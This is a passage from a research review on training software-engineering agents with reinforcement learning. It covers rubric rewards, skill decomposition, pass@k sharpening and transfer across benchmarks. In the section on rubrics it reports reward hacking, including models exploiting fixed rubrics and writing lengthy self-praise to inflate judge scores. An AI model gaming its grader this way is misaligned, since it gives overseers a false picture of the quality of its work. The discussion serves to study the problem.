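Rubrics are the most direct attempt to grade what tests can't. Somebody writes down the criteria, and a model scores the work against them. For software agents, most of the criteria so far describe how the agent works. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) scores each action partly on the information it is likely to produce, how well it advances the solution, and whether it avoids errors and repetition. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) writes a separate rubric for each issue, which may list the files to look at, the kind of edit to make, and a limit on the number of steps. A list of expected files and edits resembles a reference answer, so this kind of rubric may penalise a good fix in an unexpected place.

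The clearest evidence of how long training on a rubric affects a model comes from outside engineering. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to write short fiction. With a fixed rubric, the training score rose steadily toward its maximum, but the model's win rate against its original version, as scored by a stronger judge, did not consistently improve.

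They then trained each model on a single criterion, such as plot coherence. The score on that criterion kept rising, but the overall quality of the stories peaked after about 100 steps and then declined, as the model improved on the criterion at the expense of other qualities.

Their remedy is to introduce the criteria in stages. Every 100 steps, training adds a new criterion and gives it half of the total weight, and the older ones share the other half. A frozen copy of the original model compares the attempts in pairs and picks the better one on each criterion. Models trained this way kept improving for over 1,000 steps. Three professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the original's 70.5% of the time.

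The method also worked on answers to health questions, where the score rose by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for a fixed rubric. Here, most of the gain remained when the judge gave absolute scores instead of comparing pairs. Motwani and colleagues suggest this is because the health criteria are more factual, such as whether an answer lists all the side effects of a treatment. Many criteria for code are also factual, such as whether a patch duplicates an existing function, so staged rubrics might suit code too, though Motwani and colleagues have not tested this.

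*Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a simpler form of the same idea, removing a random part of the rubric at every step. It worked best when it removed 30% to 50% of the criteria. The paper trained models on medical and scientific questions. Under an ordinary rubric, the models learned to score higher with the training judge, but scores from a stronger judge not used in training showed that their answers had not improved. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training starts, much as Beam's agents do with tests.

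### Will rubrics make design trainable?

The case for optimism is that recognising a good design is easier than producing one, models are already fairly good at recognising one, and a rubric can turn that ability into a reward. The fiction experiment supports all three claims. Its final evaluation measured human preference, which the training never used. If a 4-billion-parameter model can improve at something as subjective as storytelling by comparing its own drafts, code review looks easier to train.

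Sceptics reply, also with good evidence, that a rubric only moves the exploitable target from the tests to the judge. Models have exploited fixed rubrics in fiction, medicine and science. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) collects other early signs, including models that wrote lengthy praise of their own work to raise their scores, and gains under a model's own grading that a stronger evaluator might not confirm. Introducing the criteria in stages or dropping some at random slows exploitation, but neither removes the judge's biases.

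These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a model can gain real quality from a rubric early in training and lose it later, as the single-criterion experiment shows. A rubric's practical value depends on how much the model improves before its rubric score and true quality diverge, and on whether anybody measures true quality closely enough to stop training in time. For code, measuring it would mean showing maintainers a sample of patches throughout training. None of the software-agent experiments described here did that, so we don't know whether any of them would have narrowed the 24-point gap.

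The outlook also depends on the quality being trained. Several complaints about AI-written code concern flaws visible in the patch, such as unused functions, duplicated logic, or a style that doesn't match the rest of the project. Avoiding these flaws seems trainable now, because one judge can point to the offending line and a second can confirm it. A program can check for some of them without a rubric.

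Choosing between two sound designs is much harder to grade. Suppose the billing library needs to support a second currency. One patch adds a currency argument to 40 functions, and another introduces a type that combines an amount of money with its currency. The second takes more work to review but will probably prevent mistakes later. Masud and colleagues point out that software has competing criteria that are hard to reduce to a single number. A rubric with fixed weights sets in advance how much extra review a safer design is worth, so training would teach one answer for every project, even though the right answer depends on the project's plans and the people who maintain it.

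### Quality that takes years to appear

A design is maintainable if people can still change it easily and safely several years later, after the requirements have changed and its author has left. A judge who reads the patch today can only guess whether they will be able to.

A benchmark can simulate some of that future in less time. In most benchmarks, each task starts from clean, human-written code, so an agent never has to work with the results of its own earlier decisions. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) has agents extend their own code repeatedly, and measures at each stage how verbose the code has become and how far its structure has eroded. It also cites a benchmark that chains an agent's work across 98 milestones, with pass rates falling from 80% to 38%, but that benchmark grades only whether the code passes. According to the research that *SlopCodeBench* reviews, models' code is already more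 complex per line than human code, and repeated revision introduces faults that tests miss.

Benchmarks like these suggest a way to turn part of maintainability into an automatic reward. The model in training would build a feature. A separate model with fixed weights would then make ten changes to the result, and the reward would be the share of those changes that pass their tests. A tangled design would lose points when changes to it failed, so nobody would have to define "tangled".

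The cost would be high but not prohibitive. A run of 204,800 attempts would require about two million further attempts to make the changes, which would cost between $205,000 and $2 million at Redwood's rough figure of $0.10 to $1 each. The later changes would have to be hidden and varied, or the model would learn to prepare only for those ten. The reward would also measure how easily another model can maintain the code, and a structure that suits a model might not suit a person.

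Even so, somebody has to write the ten changes, and can include only those they thought of. In a real project, the expensive changes often come from events that nobody expected, such as a new tax law or a company disappearing when the software depends on its service. Other evidence comes from people, for instance whether other teams choose to build on an interface and whether new colleagues can understand it without help.

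A project's history partly records how well its design held up. An exercise could replay that history by giving the model the code from 2016 and then the change requests that arrived over the next ten years. But those requests refer to the design the developers chose, and many would make no sense for a different one. To compare two designs fairly, a grader would need to know how well both held up, and there is no such record for the rejected design because nobody maintained it.

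## Can engineering be split into exercises that are trained one at a time?

Maintaining software over many years consists of small jobs, such as finding a faulty function, correcting it and writing a test. A program can grade many of these jobs, though nobody can grade ten years of maintenance in one exercise. A laboratory might therefore train a model on each job in turn and expect it to become a competent engineer.

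Training engineering skills one at a time works only if three things hold. Developers must be able to grade the parts separately, with scores that reflect how useful each part is. Training on one part must not make the model worse at another. And a model that is good at the parts must be able to combine them to do whole tasks well. Experiments so far give the most support to separate grading and the least to combination.

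### Finding the code

The easiest part to isolate is finding the code that needs to change. Sutawika, Soni and colleagues (2026), in *CodeScout*, trained Qwen3 models to read an issue, search the codebase with ordinary command-line tools, and list the files, modules and functions to edit. The grader compares each list with the places that the human-written fix changed, using a measure called F1:

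F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of listed places that are correct, and recall is the share of correct places that the model listed. If the leap-year fix changed one function and the model lists that function and one other, precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is about 0.67. The reward is the sum of the F1 scores for files, modules and functions.

The grader never runs the project's code, so nobody has to install it, which is the step where most packaging fails. The team had 39,000 exercises available from 128 projects. Training raised the 14-billion-parameter model's function-level F1 on SWE-bench Verified from 16.1% to 40.3%.

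The team then gave this model's lists to two other agents, without changing their weights, and counted the issues they resolved. For comparison, it also gave the agents the correct locations, taken from the human fix.

| Agent writing the patch | No list | CodeScout's list | Correct locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.4% | 17.2% | 19.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 45.2% | 46.0% | 52.0% |

The weaker agent gained 3.8 points, but the stronger one gained only 0.8, or four issues out of 500. The stronger agent can presumably find most of this code by itself. Even with the correct locations, it failed on 48% of the issues, so most of its remaining failures must have other causes.

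In *One Tool Is Enough*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) found an even smaller effect on the whole task. Their system, RepoNavigator, has one tool, which jumps from a name in the code to its definition. Reinforcement learning raised the overlap between the functions RepoNavigator listed and the correct ones from 23.0% to 26.8%. When a fixed repair procedure used these lists, the share of issues resolved rose from 14.74% to 15.03%, a difference of one or two issues.

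The same comparison shows that a part's score can be a poor guide to its value. Two older search methods, Agentless and LocAgent, had almost identical overlap scores of about 12.3%, but the repair procedure resolved 10.1% of the issues with Agentless and 13.0% with LocAgent. The overlap score treats missing and irrelevant functions as similar errors, but they may affect the agent that uses the list differently. Sutawika and colleagues argue that irrelevant code does more harm, because an agent can usually find a missing function with a few more searches.

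A grader for one part therefore depends on an assumption about what the next part needs. Grading a search against the human fix adds the assumption that only the code the human edited is useful. But an engineer fixing the leap-year bug may also need to read the invoice code that calls the date function, even if that code doesn't change. *CodeGrep* (2026) instead takes its training labels from records of earlier agents' work. It also leaves the agent that writes the patch unchanged, so any change in the result comes from the search.

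### Fixing and testing

*Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained one model for two jobs. (This team, mostly at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is not the one that ran the Kaggle experiments.) As BugFixer, the model writes a patch and earns a reward of 1 if the project's tests pass. As TestWriter, it writes a test and earns 1 if the test fails on the faulty code and passes once the human-written fix is applied. The model does each job in a single written answer, without a long session at a command line.

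The team first trained the model on about 150 billion tokens, largely from GitHub, and then trained it to imitate reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. By then the model was good at finding the right files, so the team used reinforcement learning only for the edits.

A fixed procedure then combines the two jobs. The model writes 40 patches and 40 tests for an issue, and a program runs every patch against every test. The program picks the patch that does best at fixing failing tests without breaking passing ones. This raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 48.0%, with one patch and one test, to 60.4%. Three patches and three tests did better than a majority vote among 40 patches, so the tests provided information that extra patches did not.

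But the Kimi-Dev team designed that procedure, and the model only filled in its steps. To test whether the skills would help an agent that chooses its own steps, the team trained the model to imitate 5,016 recorded attempts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The resulting agent resolved 48.6% of the issues with one patch per issue. The team also trained three earlier versions of the model on the same recordings, including the original Qwen2.5-72B. The fully trained version needed only about 100 recordings to match the original's result with all 5,016.

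That is strong evidence for practising parts first, but weaker evidence for using reinforcement learning to train them. The version trained only on the GitHub material performed about as well as the later ones once it had 200 recordings. With no recordings, the version trained by reinforcement learning did worse than the one just before it. The team suggests that it may have adapted too closely to the fixed format.

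The agents' records also show that most of the improvement came from better first drafts, the kind of work that BugFixer had practised. In three runs over the 500 issues, the agent built on the original model had a correct patch 484 times when it first finished editing, and the agent built on the fully trained model had one 605 times. Testing and revising after that point added 94 successes for the first agent and 113 for the second. Better first drafts therefore accounted for 121 of the 140 extra successes, and better revision accounted for the other 19.

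*Nemotron-Cascade 2* reports a similar but smaller carry-over. One stage trained only code repair, with another language model judging the patches. The score rose from 41.9% to 44.3% in the fixed format and from 49.8% to 50.8% when the model worked as an agent. In these experiments, training on one part of the task improved performance on the whole task, but by less than the improvement on the part would suggest.

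### When one lesson damages another

A model's skills all depend on the same weights, so an update that improves one can make another worse. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* describes this problem in unusual detail, because NVIDIA's team trained the model in stages: first instruction following, then a mixed stage that included tool use, then human preferences, long documents, competitive programming and finally software engineering.

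The team ordered the training stages to limit how much training one skill harmed another. Training on strict instructions, such as a word limit, produced answers that people would probably like less, but training on preferences barely affected instruction-following. The team therefore trained instruction-following first, so that the later preference stage could repair the harm. Science questions, tool use and structured output shared one stage because mixing them didn't lower any benchmark scores and the model's attempts at them took similar amounts of time. Long documents had a separate stage because adding other subjects to it hurt unrelated skills.

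This order differs from the one that worked for the team's previous model. The team attributes the change to better imitation data and harder exercises, which altered how the model behaved. A laboratory may therefore have to find the right order again for each new model.

Even a careful order did not prevent all the losses. Some of the training shortened the model's reasoning, which can hurt its mathematics. To repair this, the team used earlier versions of the same model as teachers. The current model writes an answer, and for each token training computes:

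a = log(teacher's probability) − log(current model's probability)

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the current model gives it 0.3, a is about 0.69, and training makes that token more likely. This gives the model a separate signal for every token, which an outcome reward does not. The mathematics teacher was an earlier version of the model, from before any reinforcement learning. On the 2025 AIME competition, the current model's score rose from 89.9% to 92.0%, about the teacher's level, within 30 updates. Ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics reached 91.0% after 25 updates.

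Training on preferences both with and without written-out reasoning improved the preference scores slightly, but instruction-following fell so far that the team could not fully recover it, and they dropped that variant.

So forgetting seems manageable, as long as developers keep the old versions and measure every skill they care about. A skill with no benchmark, such as explaining to a colleague why the billing library rounds the way it does, could get worse without anyone noticing.

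Subjects as different as chat and mathematics may also interfere with each other more than related engineering skills do. The Kimi-Dev team trained bug fixing and test writing together, and both improved. But PIPer's score on command-line tasks fell after it was trained to set up software, though this may have been chance.

Using a separate model for each skill, as CodeScout does for search, avoids interference between skills, but the models then have to pass their results to each other. CodeScout returns a list of code locations without its reasons for rejecting others, so the agent that writes the patch may have to work out those reasons again.

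### Ten good stages

Suppose that adding a second currency to the billing library takes ten stages, from understanding the request to checking the finished invoices. If each stage succeeds 95% of the time and the failures are independent, all ten succeed with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. At 99% per stage, the figure is about 90%. A four-point improvement on each of ten separate benchmarks would therefore raise the success rate for the whole job by about 30 points. To complete 95% of the jobs, the model would need to succeed at each stage about 99.5% of the time.

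Real failures are rarely independent. If the same 5% of jobs failed at every stage, perhaps because their code is unusually obscure, the model would complete the other 95%. If no two stages ever failed on the same job, it would complete only 50%. A model that scores 95% on each of the ten benchmarks could therefore complete anywhere from 50% to 95% of jobs.

Shared failures are more harmful when one stage is supposed to check another. Kimi-Dev's BugFixer and TestWriter are the same model. If that model wrongly treats every fourth year as a leap year, it may write a faulty patch and a test that the patch passes, and the selection procedure will then favour that patch.

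Repair changes the arithmetic in the other direction. If a stage fails 5% of the time, but the agent notices a share d of its failures and repairs a share r of those, the stage's success rate becomes:

0.95 + 0.05 × d × r

If the agent noticed every failure and repaired 49% of them, the average rate in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, each stage would succeed about 97.5% of the time and the whole ten-stage job 77% of the time. If it repaired 76%, as the best agent did, the whole job would succeed 89% of the time. Training an agent to repair its mistakes could therefore improve its success on long jobs as much as making every stage more reliable.

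However, the formula treats every repair as equally easy. A wrong decision in the second stage about how to store currencies may not cause a visible failure until the ninth. Correcting it then could mean redoing most of the work in between.

### Do models learn to combine skills?

Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) tested the independence assumption with school mathematics in *h1*. They linked short word problems so that the answer to one supplied a number in the next. In their example, a babysitter's earnings of $10 determine the price of a wallet, $100. The amount still needed for the wallet determines the number of pages in a letter, and the final answer is the number of pages somebody writes in a year. The grader checks only that final answer.

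The untrained model, Qwen-2.5-3B, solved 82.8% of the single problems. The table compares its results on chains with what independent errors would predict.

| Problems in the chain | Prediction from single problems | Before training | After training on chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68.5% | 35.1% | 58.5% |
| 3 | 56.7% | 20.1% | 37.8% |
| 4 | 47.0% | 6.7% | 18.8% |
| 5 | 38.9% | 3.6% | 9.8% |

The model therefore did much worse on chains than its success on single problems would suggest. Motwani and colleagues explain this as a separate skill of keeping track of intermediate results, and add it to the model of errors:

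s_j = p × σ_j × s_(j−1)

Here s_j is the probability that everything is still correct after step j, p is the success rate on a single problem, and σ_j is the reliability of carrying the work forward to that step. For a chain of two, the results imply a σ of about 0.51, so linking the problems lost about half of the answers that would otherwise have been correct. Substituting new numbers may also make some of the problems harder, and σ would include that effect.

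More training on single problems raised the score on chains of two only from 35.1% to 39.4%, and the paper reports no improvement on longer chains. Training only on chains of five also failed, because the model almost never solved one. Starting with single problems and adding one link at a time worked better. For example, training on chains of up to three raised the score on chains of four from 6.7% to 15.6%, which gave the model enough successes to learn from in the next stage. The trained model still scored below the independent prediction at every length.

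*Select and Improve* (2026) found a stricter limit. Its exercises chain together calculations in a finite field, a number system with a finite set of values. One model was first trained to imitate solutions to the individual calculations and to some two-part chains, while another was trained to imitate only solutions to the individual calculations. Both were then trained by reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts. The model that had trained on two-part chains improved on harder ones. The other had learned the individual calculations but did not improve at all.

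The paper notes that this conflicts with Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025), who found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. One possible explanation is that chains of three or more were too hard to start with. If the second model solved none of them, it had no training signal. Gradually lengthening the chains worked in *h1*, which fits this explanation, but neither paper tests it on the other's problems.

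In all these exercises, someone else has already decided which skill comes next. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes three increasingly complex levels of dependence among skills, and notes that researchers know much less about how reinforcement learning affects composition than about how prompting or imitation does. Engineering skills rarely follow a fixed order. An engineer adding a currency may discover during testing that the original request made no sense, and must then decide whether to start over. The mathematics results are therefore more likely to understate than overstate how hard it is to combine engineering skills.

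### What the parts leave out

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon makes the case for working in parts with a story about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches each have 1,000 pieces. Tempus's unfinished watch falls apart when he is interrupted. Hora builds stable assemblies of ten pieces and then joins them, so he loses only the assembly he is working on. If there is a 1% chance of an interruption with each piece, Hora finishes an assembly about 90% of the time, while Tempus finishes a watch about four times in 100,000 attempts.

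A tested component helps a programmer the way a stable assembly helps Hora, because it survives a mistake made elsewhere. But Simon also explains when a system can safely be divided into parts. He calls a system nearly decomposable if its parts interact weakly compared with the interactions inside each part. Each part then behaves almost independently in the short run and depends on the others only in aggregate in the long run. His example is a building with well-insulated rooms, where the temperature evens out quickly within a room but slowly between rooms.

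When software is written in separate modules, a maintainer can often fix a bug in one without considering the others. For example, they can correct the date function without thinking about how invoices look. But over several years, the modules affect each other through shared assumptions, and an hour-long training exercise contains very little of that interaction.

Some of the interaction between pieces of code appears sooner. Suppose one exercise asks for code that rounds each line of an invoice to the nearest cent, and another asks for code that rounds the total. Three lines of $10.004 each round to $10.00 and add up to $30.00, but their unrounded total of $30.012 rounds to $30.01. Both solutions pass their own tests, but the combined invoice doesn't add up. A test of the complete invoice would catch the error, but someone would have to think to write it.

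Setting priorities is harder to train through separate exercises. An engineer with one free week might speed up the monthly billing run, fix the leap-year bug, or prepare to support a second currency. Three exercises can train a model to do each of these, but none of them gives it practice in choosing between them. Separate scores also don't show when a shortcut that speeds up the billing run would make the second currency harder to add.

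The computer scientist Peter Naur makes a deeper objection in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). He argues that a programmer's main product is a theory of the program rather than its text. By a theory he means an understanding of how the program relates to the world, why each part is the way it is, and how to change it sensibly. He describes a team that set out to extend another team's compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The new team had the full code, the documentation and advice from the original developers. Yet several of its proposed extensions ignored facilities that the compiler's structure already offered and added patches that would have ruined its simplicity. The original developers saw the problem at once and could suggest simple alternatives.

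Naur concludes that nobody can rebuild a program's theory from its documentation alone. If he is right, training on isolated changes misses the most important thing a maintainer knows. The agent learns to make reasonable changes to unfamiliar code, because each exercise starts with a new codebase and ends before the agent can use what it learned about that code in later work.

However, Naur's evidence is a few cases from his own experience, all involving people. A language model can read a whole library in minutes, and might build an adequate theory each time it starts work. The CodeMidas agents did learn to read more before their first edit. But Naur's new team also had everything it needed to read, and its changes might well have passed the compiler's tests. Exercises graded only by tests can't distinguish a model that understands the design from one that works around it.

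### Exercises that cover the whole job

Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, wants to make the exercises more like the job. In *How to fully automate software engineering* (2025), Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu argue that reinforcement learning now produces models that are good at narrow tasks but generalise poorly, because of the exercises rather than the algorithm. They compare current environments to learning software engineering without internet access, without standard features of the usual tools, and without ever working with more than two people at once. They propose first training the model on recordings of professionals at work, so that it sometimes succeeds, and then using reinforcement learning in much richer environments. They expect that models will eventually learn from their successes and failures in real work.

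Mechanize sells such environments, so it has a commercial reason to call them the bottleneck. But Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that some skills remain hard to grade, such as writing maintainable code and handling vague customer requests or "trapdoor decisions", which are easy to make and hard to reverse. A larger environment lets the model practise these skills but doesn't score them.

Larger exercises also have lower pass rates. If a job has ten independent stages and the model succeeds at each one half the time, it completes about one job in 1,000, and a group of 64 attempts contains a success about 6% of the time. If it succeeds at each stage 70% of the time, it completes 2.8% of jobs, and the group contains a success about 84% of the time. Training on parts first can therefore make training on whole jobs possible, even if it can't replace it. The results from *h1* and *Kimi-Dev* both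 favour this order, though neither experiment compared equal amounts of training on parts alone, whole jobs alone, and parts followed by whole jobs.

*The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (2025), by the same three authors, proposes replication training, a way to obtain large exercises without writing a new grader for each. The model receives a detailed specification and an existing program, and has to build a new program that behaves the same way. The grader gives both programs the same inputs and compares what they do. The paper suggests starting with small command-line tools and moving on to larger applications. The CodeMidas exercises apply the same idea to single features.

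Replicating a program gives the model practice in many skills that fixing single bugs does not. The model has to plan the structure of a whole program, keep the parts consistent and notice its own mistakes over a long stretch of work. It can divide the program differently from the original, because the reward depends only on behaviour. Partial credit is easy to give, because a half-finished copy will match the original on some inputs and not on others.

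But the original program already determines what to build. If the billing library still contained the leap-year bug, a perfect copy would have to return one day for 28 February to 1 March 2024, and a correct answer would lose marks. The model doesn't have to set priorities either, because it has to reproduce everything. If the software is well known, the model may have seen the original code during pretraining, and could then score well by remembering it.

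Rebuilding software to match an existing version is also real work. One example is Jarred Sumner's July 2026 port of Bun, the program he created for running JavaScript. The port counters the objection that replication exercises are artificial, but it doesn't show whether training on them makes a model a better engineer. In a port, the old version determines most of what the new one should do, and existing tests can check much of the result. The tests can't check whether the maintainers understand the new code as well as they understood the old.

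## Does training on checkable tasks improve work that cannot be checked?

Tests can't check whether maintainers understand a program, so practice at porting code can't directly train a model to write code that people understand. That skill might still improve if what the model learns from checkable exercises carries over to other work. Whether it carries over depends partly on whether RLVR teaches a model new skills or only makes it use more often the skills it had already absorbed from text. Researchers call the second effect sharpening.

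### Many attempts at the same problem

To tell the two apart, researchers take a model before RLVR, called the base model, and the same model afterwards, and give both many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For one problem that the model solves with probability p, it is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose the base model fixes the leap-year bug in 30% of its attempts and a rounding bug in 2%. After training, it fixes the leap-year bug in 80% of its attempts, but the rounding bug in only 0.02%.

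| | Leap-year bug, per attempt | Rounding bug, per attempt | Both bugs, pass@1 | Both bugs, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 80% | 0.02% | 40% | 52.5% |

With one attempt, the trained model is more than twice as good. But with 256 attempts, the base model almost always fixes both bugs, while the trained model usually fixes only one. A crossover like this suggests that training made familiar solutions more frequent without adding many new ones.

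In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models on the first attempt, but the base models solved more when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. They found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, one base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did. In one of the team's own training runs, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

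The team also looked for solutions that only the trained model could produce. On the 2024 AIME, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model solved. It also assigned fairly high probabilities to the trained model's written solutions, though that comparison covered only two problems. By contrast, a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning stayed well ahead of its base model no matter how many attempts both had.

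*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) criticizes pass@k for counting right answers reached by bad reasoning, some of which a base model will produce in hundreds of attempts. When both the reasoning and the answer had to be correct, training helped at every value of k. Luck may well explain part of the mathematics results, but Yue and colleagues read the base model's answers to the 25 hardest school-level problems it had solved and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. Lucky guesses also seldom pass a full set of software tests, yet the pass@k curves of the base and trained models crossed in programming too.

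### When a crossover is real

*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) examined whether these crossovers could be due to chance. Among nine public models tested with the usual limits on answer length, only one had a statistically supported crossover, and only narrowly. The length limit also affected the result. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, the base version of DeepScaleR, a small model, ran out of space in 30.6% of its attempts, compared with 12.2% for the trained version, and never overtook the trained version. It did overtake it when the limit was 32,000 tokens.

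Yang then gave four trained models and their base models 128 attempts at each of 1,060 competition problems, using the longer limit. The table shows each trained model's lead over its base model in percentage points.

| Trained model | Weights | Lead with 1 attempt | Lead with 128 attempts | Supported crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 1.5 billion | 7.6 | −2.0 | Yes |
| ProRL | 1.5 billion | 11.4 | −2.1 | Yes |
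| AceReason-Nemotron | 7 billion | 5.3 | 0.8 | No |
| Skywork-OR1 | 7 billion | 3.7 | −0.1 | No |

ProRL is the most interesting of the four because it attributes crossovers to training runs that are too short, and it trains its model for much longer. On these problems, that model had the largest gain with one attempt but still fell behind with many. The larger models did not clearly fall behind, but their training also differed from that of the smaller ones, so size may not be the reason.

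The losses came from a small number of problems. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts, while ProRL solved one of them 105 times and the other never. Most problems that a base model solved only once in 128 to 256 attempts became two to seven times easier after training. But the trained models stopped solving 2% to 3% of the problems their base models could solve. They kept returning to the same wrong answer on those problems, usually even when Yang supplied the beginning of a correct solution.

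A small net loss can hide real gains. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that after ordinary GRPO training, the model lost 6.3% of the problems that the base model could solve and newly solved 5.4%. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since a model that very rarely solves a problem can fail it 256 times and then succeed.

Rising pass@k doesn't settle the question either. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a model with 1 billion weights through training on school word problems. Its pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and its pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%, so by the usual test it had learned to solve more problems. Bangera and Gupta still call the effect sharpening, partly because the base model could already solve nearly all the problems. They also trained simple detectors to find planted reasoning mistakes from the model's internal activity, and these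 worked no better at the end of the model's training than at the start.

### Work in several steps

Most of these experiments ask for a single written answer, but an engineer's next command depends on the result of the last one. Yue's team suggested that models might learn more from practicing this kind of step-by-step work.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested this with a search tool. They trained a model with 7 billion weights on 200 questions, once by reinforcement learning and once by imitation. The hardest test questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding out who directed a film and then where that person came from. Each trained model had 64 attempts at each question, with up to five searches per attempt.

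| Test (100 questions each) | Base model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two separate searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Two searches in sequence | 77 | 73 | 81 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands what agents can do when the work has dependent steps, but the evidence is thin. On the sequential questions, the trained model gained five and lost one. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. The evidence that it outperforms imitation is stronger, since it solved nine questions that the imitation model couldn't and missed only one that the imitation model could. The trained model gained nothing in mathematics, which it wasn't trained on.

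*KARL* (2026) reports a larger effect for another search agent. After three rounds of reinforcement learning, the agent's best score in two attempts was higher than its base model's best in sixteen. However, sixteen attempts may be too few to show whether the base model would overtake the trained agent if both had more attempts.

The same limitation applies to the software agent in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*. After an imitation stage, reinforcement learning raised the share of issues it solved within eight attempts from 30.2% to 41.6% on an outside benchmark, SWE-PolyBench, and from 19.6% to 22.8% on SWE-bench Pro. The gain with one attempt was almost as large on codebases excluded from training (7.8 points) as on issues the agent had practised (8.3 points). But even with eight attempts, the agent never completed a task on DeepSWE, where the features are larger.

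Two other papers suggest that sharpening depends on how developers train the model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes using a planned sequence of easier exercises to lead up to those the model never solves, as *h1* did with chained mathematics problems. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found sharpening when reinforcement learning followed imitation on the same questions. Applying reinforcement learning without imitation to a model still in pretraining improved both pass@1 and pass@32.

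This dispute matters less for work that nobody can check automatically. A base model that fixes a bug once in 256 attempts is useful if tests can identify the good patch. Without tests, somebody would have to read all 256, so in practice the first attempt matters most, and RLVR improves first attempts most reliably. If a model has absorbed good judgement about software design from its training text, getting it to use that judgement more consistently could be very valuable. But exercises graded by tests reward good judgement only when it helps the code pass.

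### Carrying a skill to other subjects

Skills can carry over between checkable subjects, though unevenly. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a separate model on each of four such subjects and tested it on the other three. The paper calculates a bound on each model's accuracy instead of relying only on its test score. The trained model improved on the base model in nine of the twelve combinations. Training on mathematics helped in every other subject, with a gain of 25.9 points in general reasoning. Training on database queries did not help with mathematics, and training on other subjects left the bounds for database queries very low.

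*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares checkable work with open-ended work by varying the prompts and the reward separately. Training on ordinary conversation, with a reward model scoring the answers, improved mathematics and code nearly as much as RLVR on mathematics did. But when an automatic check supplied the reward, improvement on open-ended tasks levelled off whatever the prompts were. Larger gains on these tasks required a reward model, and they grew as the prompts became more open-ended.

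This suggests that training on checkable tasks helps open-ended work a little and then stops helping. It also fits the sharpening account, because a model that gets better at mathematics by training on conversation probably already had the mathematical ability. However, the models were small and wrote each answer in one turn without extended reasoning. Other models judged the open-ended answers, so part of the improvement may reflect those models' biases. Nobody has yet published the same comparison for software agents judged by experienced engineers.

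The broadest carry-over reported for software is in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*. Its researchers work for Surge AI, the company that built the training exercises. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model from Moonshot AI, once through 1,700 exercises, each with a detailed list of requirements. The reward was:

R = share of requested checks passed, or 0 if any existing behaviour broke

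An attempt that passed three of the 12 requested checks received a reward of 0.25, but one that broke an existing function received nothing, even if it passed all 12. This removes the incentive to break old features in order to add new ones. The command-line exercises had no existing behaviour to protect, so their reward was the share of checks passed.

| Benchmark | Work | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
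| SWE-bench Pro | Fixing issues | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE | Adding features | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command-line tasks | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | Harder command-line tasks | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| SWE-Marathon | Building complete systems over several hours | 5.0% | 25.0% |

The SWE-Marathon result is the most interesting, because none of the training exercises resembled the benchmark's long projects, but it has only 20 tasks and the improvement was from one task to five. In an earlier experiment by the same group, a model trained on office work, with no programming, improved from 20.5% to 26.3% on SWE-bench Pro, which is a further hint that skills can carry over. SWE-RL had also improved at some tasks outside its training.

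The Surge team compared the records of the original and trained models on the same tasks. When the original model failed, it had usually come close to succeeding. Its median failed attempt on DeepSWE passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. In one case, it implemented almost all of the 20 requirements but put two functions in the wrong place. In another, it assumed that a two-dimensional physics problem was one-dimensional, then tested its program on data based on the same assumption.

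The trained model checked its assumptions more independently. When it had to write a decompression program without a working one to compare it with, it first wrote a compressor. It could then compress data and check whether its decompressor recovered the original. The team concludes that the model learned how to finish work more than it learned new subjects.

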